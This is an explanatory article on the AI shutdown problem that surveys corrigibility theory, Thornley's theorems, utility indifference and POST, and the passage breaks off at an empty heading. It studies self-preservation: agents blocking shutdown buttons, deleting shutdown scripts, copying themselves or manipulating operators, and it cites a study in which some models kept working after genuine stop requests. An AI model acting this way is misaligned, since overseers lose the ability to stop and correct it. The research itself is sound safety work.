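# Shutdownability and usefulness in capable AI agents

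## What it means for an agent to be shutdownable and useful

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, and sending messages, and it looks at the results before choosing its next step. Its operators sometimes need it to stop, for example because the task has changed or the agent is doing damage. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that stops on command and is otherwise good at its work. This is difficult because an agent that plans well can work out that it will achieve less if it stops.

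Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) first set out the problem in *Corrigibility*. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they studied shutdown as a crude form of correction that is simple enough to model mathematically. In their model, the agent has a shutdown button. Its goals should give it a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, no reason to cause the press, and a reason to ensure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. None of the designs they tried met all five requirements.

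The philosopher Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, cut the list down to three requirements. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

An agent is shutdownable if it stops when told to and does not interfere with the decision to stop it. It is useful if it pursues its goals competently the rest of the time. The shutdown button stands for any command to stop, and Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to install a literal one. A corrigible agent must do more, such as letting people modify it and repairing the button if it breaks.

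Soares and colleagues aimed the ban on causing the shutdown command at an agent that expects shutdown to serve its own goals better but cannot reach the button itself. Such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban because he sees nothing clearly wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Much of this disagreement goes away if the ban covers only manipulation, because an agent that honestly reports its own fault also makes a shutdown more likely, and nobody wants to forbid that.

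Shutdownability is not a concern for many existing systems. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not know that people could switch it off and could not stop them, so they alone decide whether it keeps running. The problem arises when an agent knows about the shutdown button and can interfere, for example by disabling it, copying itself to another server or persuading its operators not to press it. An agent can have a motive to do this without fearing death, because it cannot finish its task once it is shut down. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Current agents do not always stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and tested how seven recent models responded. Refusals and delays made up only 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the set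 of tasks, but no model complied in every scenario. Some agents continued unfinished work even after verifying that the request was genuine.

### An agent that discovers facts

Thornley's running example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. The agent takes one action at each timestep. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down. For this agent, a row of numbers can represent a trajectory. In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, for example, the agent discovers six facts at the first timestep, two at the second, and then shuts down. This trajectory has length 2, because the timestep of the shutdown does not count.

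An agent seldom knows which trajectory will follow from an action. Each action instead gives it a lottery, which is a set of possible trajectories, each with the probability the agent assigns to it. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs and may be wrong. Suppose the agent notices that its operators mean to shut it down soon. It can leave the shutdown button alone, or it can spend the first timestep blocking the button and not find the one fact it would have found in that time. The numbers below come from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), where the agent makes paperclips, but they work just as well for facts.

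| The agent's choice | If it runs for one timestep | If it runs for two timesteps | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 fact (probability 0.9) | 3 facts (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 facts (probability 0.1) | 2 facts (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts will block the button even without a goal of surviving, because the expected number is 1.8 if it blocks the button and 1.2 if it doesn't.

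In this literature, an agent's preferences are mostly defined by its behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X when both are available, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. Thornley's argument doesn't require that the agent really want anything, only that it act as though it does.

Suppose a fact-discovering agent can have a short trajectory or a long one, and can find zero to five facts in either. To be competent, it must prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. Otherwise nobody could rely on it to find five facts when it could find five. These preferences alone do not settle whether it prefers five facts in a short trajectory to three in a long one, the reverse, or neither. There are 36 such pairs of short and long trajectories. They matter for shutdown because an agent that prefers the long trajectory has a reason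 to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers the short one has a reason to get it pressed.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It is indifferent if any improvement to either option, however small, makes it prefer that option, and any worsening makes it prefer the other. It has a preferential gap if its lack of preference survives some such improvement or worsening. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short run and a long run that each yield three facts, and the long run is then improved to yield four. If the agent now reliably takes the long run, that is consistent with indifference. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap. People seem to have such gaps. For someone torn between careers in law and music, an extra hundred dollars a year as a lawyer rarely settles the choice. An agent with no preferential gaps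 satisfies a condition that decision theorists call Completeness.

The distinction between indifference and a preferential gap matters because an agent is indifferent between running and stopping only while the two are worth exactly the same to it, and their worth keeps changing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins money in a lottery. Running is now worth more to it than stopping, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. An agent that suffers a loss has a reason to cause its shutdown. A designer who relies on indifference therefore has to keep rebalancing the two values as the agent learns and acts, whereas a preferential gap can persist through some good or bad news without any adjustment.

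### Not minding, not caring and wanting to stop

Three quite different agents would leave the fact-discovering agent's button unblocked, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

One of them does not mind whether it runs for a short or a long time. Faced with the choice in the table, it compares the options separately for each run length. If the run lasts one timestep, leaving the button alone yields one fact instead of none. If it lasts two, leaving the button alone yields three facts instead of two. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, and the better chance of a long run does not affect its choice. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths. In everyday speech the agent is indifferent to shutdown, though in the strict vocabulary its lack of preference may be indifference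 or a preferential gap.

This agent can still plan. For a run of a given length, it will give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next timestep. But not minding shutdown is weaker than respecting the shutdown command. Soares and colleagues describe an indifferent agent that is about to write the control software for heavy construction machinery. They prove that it would not give up anything, however small, to make the machinery obey shutdown commands as well.

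Another agent wants as many facts as possible at the next timestep and gives no weight to anything later. It too leaves the button alone, since blocking it would mean giving up a fact now for a benefit that comes only later. But the same impatience hurts its ordinary work. Offered 50 facts now or 101 one timestep later, it takes the 50. A timestep is only as long as one action, so the agent would never open a document to learn something two actions later. Thornley remarks that such agents would seem to an observer to be "flailing wildly". The agent may not even obey an order to stop, since it has no reason to comply if it could get one more fact at that same timestep.

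Patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later, comes in degrees, so a designer could aim for an agent patient enough to do some useful work but too impatient to scheme. Thornley thinks this has some promise. But his theorems show that, under his conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button.

The remaining kind of agent wants to be shut down. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such agents. They argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals, and that an agent with this goal is less likely to gather resources or defend itself than one built to make paperclips. If it escaped control, it would shut itself down, which would alert its developers to what it could do. But if it had access to its own off-button, it would press it and do no further work.

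*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that shuts itself down instead of working fairly safe but not very useful. To get any facts from it, the operators would have to keep the shutdown button out of its reach. The agent would then want the button pressed but be unable to press it, which is the situation Soares and colleagues warned about. It would violate either the ban on causing the shutdown command or the requirement to do competent work.

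### Useful to whom

The third requirement is that the agent pursue its own goals competently, which doesn't guarantee that those goals are the right ones. In Thornley's 2025 paper, for example, designers try to align an agent with human preferences but end up with one that cares only about paperclips, though it may be extremely competent at making them.

An agent's usefulness can mean how well it achieves its own goal or how well its principal fares. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and who may order it to stop. Suppose a hospital sets an agent to find out why patients on one ward keep falling ill, but training has left the agent with the goal of discovering as many facts as possible, about anything. If it counts the ceiling tiles, it does well by its own goal, but the hospital learns nothing it needed.

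The main reason to want a shutdown button is that an agent's goal may differ from what its principal wants. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent's normal goal is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and the programmers do not trust it. An agent that always did what its principal wanted would also stop whenever its principal wanted, so nobody would need to solve the shutdown problem separately. Thornley turns to the button because creating such an agent has so far proved difficult.

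An agent can be useful in one sense and not the other, particularly when the question is how long it should run. When the hospital halts the agent among the ceiling tiles, the agent does worse by its own count of facts, but the hospital is better off. Conversely, an agent that does not care how long it runs may discover as many facts as possible in the time it gets and still serve the hospital badly, because the hospital would have wanted a longer run. Thorstad argues that longer runs should often be preferred because the agent can use them to go on doing good, and that an agent trained not to care about length gives up that benefit. He calls this loss a safety tax, meaning performance sacrificed to make a system safer. Whether such an agent "pursues goals competently" depends on whether its goal is to discover the most facts in the time available or simply the most facts, and Thornley's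 three requirements do not specify which.

Either property is easy to get without the other. A program that halts as soon as it starts is perfectly shutdownable but useless. An agent that is only useful pursues its goal well and may resist shutdown when people find out that the goal was wrong. In a footnote, Thornley explains that building agents that are only shutdownable would not be enough, because AI developers might still choose to build ones that are only useful. A design that makes agents safe to stop but poor at their jobs offers no protection if competing developers don't use it.

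A competent agent carries a task through many timesteps. Such agents need not mind being switched off if at least one would trade 50 facts now for 101 later but give up nothing to make its run longer. Thornley's theorems suggest that no agent can do both while meeting a few conditions that look innocent. Thorstad doubts that the theorems describe an agent that has been asked to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to, and an agent that cares about what people want might do the same.

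Even if we can build an agent that does not mind being shut down, it may be less useful. Neutrality as Thornley defines it also covers endings that nobody ordered. If a flat battery ends the run just as a shutdown command does, a neutral agent will not go out of its way to recharge.

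## Theorems that link useful preferences to caring about shutdown

Thornley's three theorems are about an agent that has finished training and has settled beliefs and preferences. He lists conditions on those preferences and proves how an agent that meets them will treat its shutdown button. He spells out the conditions at length so that designers can look for one to break. If agents that meet every condition will often interfere with the button, a designer who wants an agent that leaves it alone has to find a condition that the agent can break while staying useful. It also follows that nobody can be more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than they are that it breaks at least one of the conditions.

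### Preferring to run is a reason to block the button

Thornley's First Theorem shows that an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause it. The theorem applies when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and its choice affects only the probability that someone presses the button at the next timestep. Suppose that probability is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 20% if it tries to prevent the press and 80% if it tries to cause it. The proof treats each action as a gamble between continuing to run and shutting down. An agent that prefers to keep running also prefers the gamble most likely to keep it running, so it tries to prevent the press, which gives it an 80% chance. The proof assumes six conditions, including that the agent thinks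 at least one timestep ahead and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

The restriction to choices that affect only whether the button is pressed matters because useful agents constantly change the chance of shutdown. An agent that does its work well gives its operators less reason to stop it, and developers don't want to train away that good work.

### Fine distinctions create preferences about shutdown

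An agent with no preference between running and stopping would fall outside the First Theorem. The Second Theorem shows how rarely a useful agent can be in that position, given three conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z. To weakly prefer X to Y is to prefer X or be indifferent.
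- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so it has no preferential gaps.

Take any two lotteries X and Y between which such an agent has no preference. According to the theorem, whatever the agent prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and whatever it likes less than X it also likes less than Y. The same holds with X and Y swapped. The proof is short:

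1. Option Set Independence makes it possible to speak of the agent's preference between two lotteries without listing the other options.
2. The agent lacks a preference between X and Y. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent is indifferent. It weakly prefers X to Y and also Y to X.
3. Let X⁺ be any lottery that the agent prefers to X. It weakly prefers X⁺ to X, and X to Y, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X⁺ to Y.
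4. Suppose it also weakly preferred Y to X⁺. It weakly prefers X to Y, so by Transitivity it would weakly prefer X to X⁺. But it prefers X⁺ to X, which is a contradiction. So it prefers X⁺ to Y.
5. The same reasoning in the other direction covers lotteries that are worse than X, and exchanging X and Y gives the rest.

The fact-discovering agent has six possible short runs and six long ones. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so by the theorem it must also prefer it to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, it prefers the short run with three facts to a long run with two. For each short run, there is therefore at most one long run where the agent lacks a preference between the two. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, it can lack a preference on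 at most 6, so it has a preference on at least 30.

An agent that cares only about the total number of facts reaches this maximum. The table shows which run it prefers in each pair.

| | Long run, 0 facts | Long run, 1 fact | Long run, 2 facts | Long run, 3 facts | Long run, 4 facts | Long run, 5 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short run, 0 facts** | neither | long | long | long | long | long |
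| **Short run, 1 fact** | short | neither | long | long | long | long |
| **Short run, 2 facts** | short | short | neither | long | long | long |
| **Short run, 3 facts** | short | short | short | neither | long | long |
| **Short run, 4 facts** | short | short | short | short | neither | long |
| **Short run, 5 facts** | short | short | short | short | short | neither |

This agent has a reason to prevent shutdown in 15 pairs and a reason to cause it in another 15. An agent that preferred every long run to every short run would have no ties and would have a reason to prevent shutdown in all 36 pairs.

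The share of possible ties shrinks as the agent draws finer distinctions. If it could find anywhere from 0 to 99 facts, there would be 10,000 pairs of a shorter and a longer run, and at most 100 of them could be ties. Thornley admits that the example is "unduly precise", since a useful agent need only prefer more facts to fewer by and large. But an agent with many preferences among runs of the same length will still have many preferences between runs of different lengths.

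### Patience sets the price an agent will pay

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes resources, such as time the agent could spend finding facts. An agent might therefore prefer to keep running but still leave the button alone because interfering is not worth those resources. Thornley calls this a resource-preserving reason. The Third Theorem is about how far such reasons can be trusted.

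Thornley assumes that a number, called utility, measures how well the agent does at each timestep. For the fact-discovering agent, utility is the number of facts it discovers. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every timestep and shutdown comes at the same time. This condition, Pareto Indifference, allows a row of numbers to represent a trajectory.

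The condition that does most of the work is Minimal Patience. Let ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ be a trajectory in which the agent gets utility i at an earlier timestep and j at a later one, while a, b and c stand for whatever comes before, between and after. An agent is minimally patient if there is at least one such trajectory, some amount e greater than zero, and some k and l, for which:

- it prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, so it gives up e at the earlier timestep to get k times as much at the later one;
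- it prefers ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so it turns down an extra e at the earlier timestep when that would cost it l times as much later.

Suppose an agent would give up one fact now for two later, and would refuse one extra fact now if it cost two later. It then prefers ⟨9, 12, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩, and ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨11, 8, shutdown⟩. All three runs have the same length, so these preferences concern only the timing of facts. Now compare ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ with ⟨10, shutdown⟩, in which someone presses the button one timestep earlier. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

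- **The agent prefers the longer run.** By Transitivity, it also prefers ⟨9, 12, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It will give up a fact at the first timestep to avoid shutdown at the second.
- **The agent prefers the shorter run.** By Transitivity, it also prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨11, 8, shutdown⟩. It will give up a fact at the first timestep to bring shutdown about at the second.
- **The agent is indifferent.** Both of these results then follow.

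The general proof follows the same steps with variables in place of numbers. An agent that will sometimes give something up now for a gain later, and that ranks every pair of options, must prefer running on, prefer stopping, or be indifferent between them. In all three cases, there is a situation where it would give something up to change when it stops.

In Thornley's own example, the agent gives up more to avoid shutdown. Suppose it prefers finding 101 facts at the second timestep to finding 50 at the first, which he considers a low standard of usefulness. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or spends a timestep finding nothing first. Then it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it will give up 50 facts to avoid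 shutdown at the second timestep and find 101 facts instead.

The assumption about the empty timestep is natural for an agent that only counts facts, but it already requires the agent to compare runs of different lengths. A designer who wanted the agent not to care about length would try to prevent this. The general theorem doesn't need the assumption, because Completeness requires the agent to make some such comparison anyway.

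### How the stake grows

A more patient agent demands fewer facts later for each fact it gives up now, so it will give up more now for the same later gain. For a gain of 101 facts, an agent that demands 2.02 facts later for each fact now will give up 50, while one that demands only 1.01 will give up 100.

A discount factor makes it possible to calculate the stake for a whole run. It is the number by which an agent multiplies the worth of a reward for each timestep it has to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of one unit is worth 0.9 if it comes at the next timestep, 0.81 at the one after that, and so on. Suppose an agent earns one unit per timestep. If it shuts down after the current timestep, it loses all the later ones, which are together worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on. If the run would otherwise have gone on forever, the sum is the discount factor divided by one minus the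 discount factor. That is 9 units for a discount factor of 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. Shorter runs give smaller sums:

| Discount factor | 10 timesteps left | 100 timesteps left | 1,000 timesteps left | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 62.8 | 99.0 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 95.1 | 631.7 | 999 |

Each entry is the most that an agent maximising its expected discounted reward would give up to turn certain shutdown into certain survival. If interference lowers the chance of shutdown by only ten percentage points, the agent would give up at most a tenth as much. With ten timesteps left, the agent's patience makes little difference because little future reward remains.

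The agent can also give up time to avoid shutdown. Suppose its operators announce a shutdown that the agent can prevent only by spending every remaining timestep on preventing it and earning nothing in that time. If it succeeds, it runs indefinitely. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will do this if the shutdown is up to 6 timesteps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 68 timesteps, and with 0.999 it is 692.

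### Must a useful agent be discriminating and patient?

Thornley argues that a useful agent must prefer five facts to four, but a designer might try to get around the Second Theorem by making the agent ignore some differences in the number of facts. If it treats zero and one fact alike, two and three alike, and four and five alike, each short run can tie with two long runs, so the agent can lack a preference on 12 of the 36 pairs. If it distinguishes only between five facts and anything less, the maximum rises to 26. This reduces the conflict, but it makes the agent careless about the differences it ignores. The second agent, for example, will make no effort to find four facts rather than none when five are out of reach.

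The argument for patience is that most useful work yields its benefits late. An agent writing a program might take 100 actions, each lasting one timestep, before anyone can use the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, the finished program has to be worth more than 37,000 times as much as an immediate reward before the agent will choose it. With 0.99, it has to be worth about 2.7 times as much, and with 0.999 about 1.1 times. So the agent that would never give up more than 9 units to avoid shutdown would also abandon the program for almost any small immediate reward. Faster agents need more patience per timestep. An agent that takes ten actions a minute takes 600 in an hour, so with a discount factor of 0.99, it values a reward an hour away at about 0.25% of its full worth.

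An impatient agent can finish a long task if someone scores each action as it happens, according to how much it advances the task. The agent can then look only at its next score, because the scorer does the planning. Patience is therefore not strictly necessary for useful work. But this arrangement works only as well as the scorer can judge single steps, and it takes up the scorer's time, when people want capable agents largely so that they don't have to supervise every step. Thornley's qualified claim that agents must "by and large" be patient to be useful still holds.

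### Other proofs from other assumptions

Like Thornley, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) find that patience works against shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* considers a trained agent in a situation that its training did not cover, where it can shut down or move to a state it can keep revisiting. For any learned reward function that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the two states' rewards gives another function that fits the training equally well, since training covered neither state. A sufficiently patient agent with the new function avoids shutdown, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly. If all the reward functions that fit the training are equally likely, the agent has at most an even chance of learning one that favours shutdown, and the chance falls as the number of revisitable states grows.

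Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. On that assumption, he argues, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino snake, having never encountered one. Present-day models generalize far more than this. The objection undermines the probabilities but not the swap, so training data alone still do not determine whether an agent will accept shutdown in a new situation.

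Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that if an agent maximises one discounted sum of rewards, no single reward function can make it meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent earns nothing once it is shut down, and it has an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any it could otherwise get. Some states are catastrophic by human standards but still earn the agent a small positive reward, because the designers' reward function doesn't capture what is wrong with them. The agent has a reason to carry on through a catastrophe, since any positive reward beats zero. The result depends largely on fixing the reward for shutdown at zero, and Nayebi's remedy is to rank obedience and access to the off-switch above the task.

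### What the theorems leave open

Minimal Patience requires only one case in which the agent makes a trade, so on its own it guarantees only one case in which the agent would make a sacrifice to influence the button, and that sacrifice might be tiny. Thornley reaches his stronger conclusion by adding that useful agents make such trades in many cases. The theorem doesn't establish how often an agent would meet these cases in its ordinary work, or whether it would make the sacrifice to prevent shutdown or to cause it. The proof also compares whole trajectories, so to conclude that the agent will spend its resources on the button, we must also assume that it has some action available that turns the sacrifice into a longer or shorter run.

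The largest gap is how much reward an agent would actually lose by interfering with shutdown. Thornley himself says that the key question about impatient agents is whether people can make sure that manipulating the button always means losing more than the agent is willing to give up. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one unit of reward per timestep, a lock that takes ten units to break is enough. It stops being enough when the agent finds work that yields 100 units per timestep, because shutdown would then deprive it of 900 units of discounted reward. Interference can also take very little effort. A robot may have to barricade a door, whereas a software agent with the right permissions may be able to delete its shutdown script in a single action.

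Operators could try to deny agents the means to interfere with shutdown. Thornley thinks this would be difficult and would mean giving up a lot, because web access, ways to send messages and robot limbs would make agents more useful but also help them resist. He therefore looks for a solution in the agents' motives.

We also don't know whether real systems satisfy the conditions. Thornley proves what follows from them but does not test any AI system against them. As Thorstad notes, philosophers and economists have challenged several of the conditions as standards of rational choice, so an agent that breaks one need not be irrational. Breaking a condition doesn't guarantee safety either, because the conditions are sufficient for interference but nobody has shown that they are necessary. For example, a system whose choices change with the wording of a request may well violate Option Set Independence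 and still disable its shutdown button.

For each condition, Thornley (2024) asks whether designers could train a useful agent to break it and whether breaking it would help keep the agent shutdownable. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

| Condition | What it requires | Thornley's view of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | The agent would not think even one timestep ahead, so it could hardly be useful |
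| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher probability of whatever it prefers | The agent could not act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity | Weak preferences carry over from X to Y to Z | The agent might be useful, but it is hard to see how this would make it shutdownable |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | The same as for Transitivity |
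| Option Set Independence | Other options do not affect a preference between two lotteries | Some promise, but the known design has flaws |
| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | He was still exploring this |
| Patience | The agent accepts less now for more later | Some promise, but every degree of impatience costs usefulness or leaves some willingness to interfere |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care whether it interfered, only about what follows | The natural candidate, but nobody could be sure of the result |

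The flawed design under Option Set Independence is Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal to keep adjusting an agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to the button being pressed. If a better run becomes available, shutdown has to become more attractive too, and the agent may then prefer shutdown to a mediocre run that it used to rank equally with shutdown. Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable. Thornley later proposed training agents that violate Completeness.

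### Training an aversion to interference

Most people would want to break the last condition in the table first. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, so that it leaves the button alone even when it would rather keep running. Thornley calls this a terminal reason, because the agent would object to the interference itself. The First Theorem would not apply to such an agent. He has doubts about how general and how strong the aversion would be.

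Suppose an agent in training gets a lower reward whenever it physically blocks a person's way to the button, and after enough episodes it reliably lets the person through. This would not show that the agent had learned to avoid manipulating the button in general. A capable agent has many other ways to prevent a press. It could hide behaviour that its operators would dislike, mislead them with arguments, make promises or threats, enlist other agents, set up a decoy button, or build copies of itself that ignore the button. Developers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only a list of specific ones, because there is no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button. An agent with only a list could discover a method that nobody had thought of, and by the Third Theorem a patient agent will often sacrifice a good deal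 to look for one.

Even a fully general aversion to interfering with shutdown might be too weak. Suppose an agent dislikes interfering as much as it would dislike losing 50 units of reward. If it earns one unit per timestep and has a discount factor of 0.9, the future reward it would lose by shutting down is never worth more than 9 units, so it does not interfere. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit on the run, that reward is worth 99 units, so it does. The aversion could therefore prevent interference throughout training, where runs are short and rewards modest, and then fail in deployment when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Developers cannot look up the strength of an aversion inside a trained model, and Thornley doubts that anyone understands these systems well enough to estimate it.

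Thornley claims only that nobody could rule out a trained aversion failing, and he concludes that it can be at most part of the solution. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to resist when asked to stop, and that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment without that disposition. He also objects that the theorems leave out what an agent learns from a request to stop. His point about generalisation also supports training, because an agent that has learned to avoid deception and threats in general has some reason to avoid them around a shutdown button, even if its training never included one.

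That makes the list of narrow aversions less likely than Thornley's example suggests, but it does little to address the worry that what the agent learns may be too weak. An agent's concern for what people want also comes from training, and developers know no more about how much reward would outweigh that concern than about how much would outweigh an aversion to touching the button.

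## Preference structures meant to give both properties

Utility indifference drops one of Thornley's conditions, Option Set Independence, and Thornley's own proposal, POST, drops another, Completeness. Both designs can be illustrated with a choice in which the fact-discovering agent either continues its work or first makes itself harder to stop and discovers one fewer fact.

| The agent's choice | Facts if it stops early | Facts if it stops late | Chance of an early stop | Expected facts |
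|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| Resist | 3 | 9 | 10% | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts resists an early stop, because giving up one fact to resist makes a late stop so much more likely that the expected total rises.

### Compensation for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This does not make the AI safe, because it can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing its motive to do so by making it indifferent to being stopped. The designer adds a compensating term to the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone stops it.

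Soares and colleagues studied a version of this in a model with two decisions. The agent acts, learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. For each first action a, let:

- N(a) be what the agent expects to achieve by its normal goal if nobody presses the button;
- S(a) be what it expects to score if somebody does, under a separate goal that rewards stopping at once;
- p(a) be the probability that somebody presses it.

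Without a payment, the first action is worth (1 − p) × N + p × S, so the agent has a reason to change p whenever N and S differ. The correcting term is C(a) = N(a) − S(a), and the agent receives it only if somebody presses the button. The first action is then worth

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

The probability of a press has dropped out. N(a) is what the action would be worth to an agent that was certain nobody would press the button, so the indifferent agent plans as though nobody will, even if it expects a press. After a press, the agent can no longer change the compensation, because its first action is in the past. Only S still depends on what it does, so it stops.

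In the table, let a late stop stand for a run in which nobody presses the button, and let S be the facts found by an early stop. The payment is 10 − 4 = 6 for working and 9 − 3 = 6 for resisting. Working is then worth 10 and resisting 9, so the agent works.

The designer has to calculate the compensating reward from the right starting point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simpler version, in which the reward equals what the agent would expect once it has reached a situation where someone may stop it. That agent can still gain by avoiding such situations or by turning itself into an agent without a button. If its prospects are poor when it reaches such a situation, the reward only matches those poor prospects, so a route that avoids the button may be better.

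Even with the right compensating utility, the agent gives no weight to anything that matters only if somebody presses the button. It may therefore build subagents that ignore an instruction to stop, like the construction machinery in Soares and colleagues' example. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that follows shutdown instructions. Among other things, people must remain watchful and able to stop the agent and any subagents it builds, and the agent must lose nothing by being cautious.

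Indifference to being stopped also makes an agent worse at ordinary work. Suppose an agent can find 50 facts now or 101 at the next timestep, and there is a 95% chance that its operators will stop it in between. Waiting yields about 5 facts on average, but the indifferent agent waits because it plans as if it will not be stopped. Thornley counts this as a disadvantage of Armstrong's approach. Another disadvantage is that such an agent leaves work half-finished when it stops.

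*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes the balancing that indifference requires as nearly impossible. It proposes an agent that would rather nobody pressed the button but recognises duties not to interfere and to comply. This avoids the balancing, but designers must specify the duties without loopholes and reliably train the agent to follow them, which is much the same problem as training an aversion to interference.

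### Managing the news

N(a) is what the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. The agent can therefore raise N(a) without finding more facts, by influencing the circumstances in which people press it. Suppose it is about to open an archive that is equally likely to hold 20 facts or none. If the contents don't affect whether people stop the agent, N is 10. But the agent could arrange in advance to send its operators an alarming message if the archive is empty, so that they stop it. Then nobody presses the button only if the archive holds 20 facts, so N is 20. The agent would give up almost 10 facts to make this arrangement, although it doesn't make the archive any more likely to hold facts.

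In the problem of managing the news, an agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad news and to block shutdown after good news, because both raise the average outcome among runs that nobody stops. These actions violate the bans on causing and preventing the shutdown command.

A designer can remove this incentive by setting the payment for each piece of news to what the agent would have achieved with that particular archive if nobody had pressed the button. The plan is then worth (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 whatever the agent arranges. To do this, the designer must separate what a press causes from what merely accompanies it, which is easy with an archive and harder when the agent acts all over the internet. Even with this change, the agent plans as though it will not have to stop.

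### Gaps between runs of different lengths

POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The agent's lack of preference between runs of different lengths must be a preferential gap. The agent prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but has no preference between either one and a short run with three. People's gaps usually close when the difference between the options becomes large enough. Someone torn between law and music will choose music if the law firm stops paying salaries. A POST agent's gaps never close, so it has no preference between a short run with no facts and a long run with a million.

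If the fact-discovering agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, the Second Theorem limits it to 6 ties among its 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. A POST agent's preferences don't satisfy Completeness, so the limit doesn't apply. It lacks a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefers more facts to fewer at each length.

The Third Theorem also assumes Completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to the other or be indifferent between them. A POST agent can instead have a preferential gap between them. It can still be patient, preferring ⟨9, 12, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩, but because of the gap, Transitivity does not determine whether it prefers ⟨9, 12, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩.

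Thornley thinks POST will be easier to train than obedience or a general aversion to resisting shutdown, because unlike those, it doesn't depend on complicated human preferences. This holds whether the agent wants facts, money or paperclips. Since preferences here are patterns of choice, developers need only train the agent to choose at random between runs of different lengths. They can do this by lowering the reward when the agent keeps choosing the same length.

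### From runs to gambles

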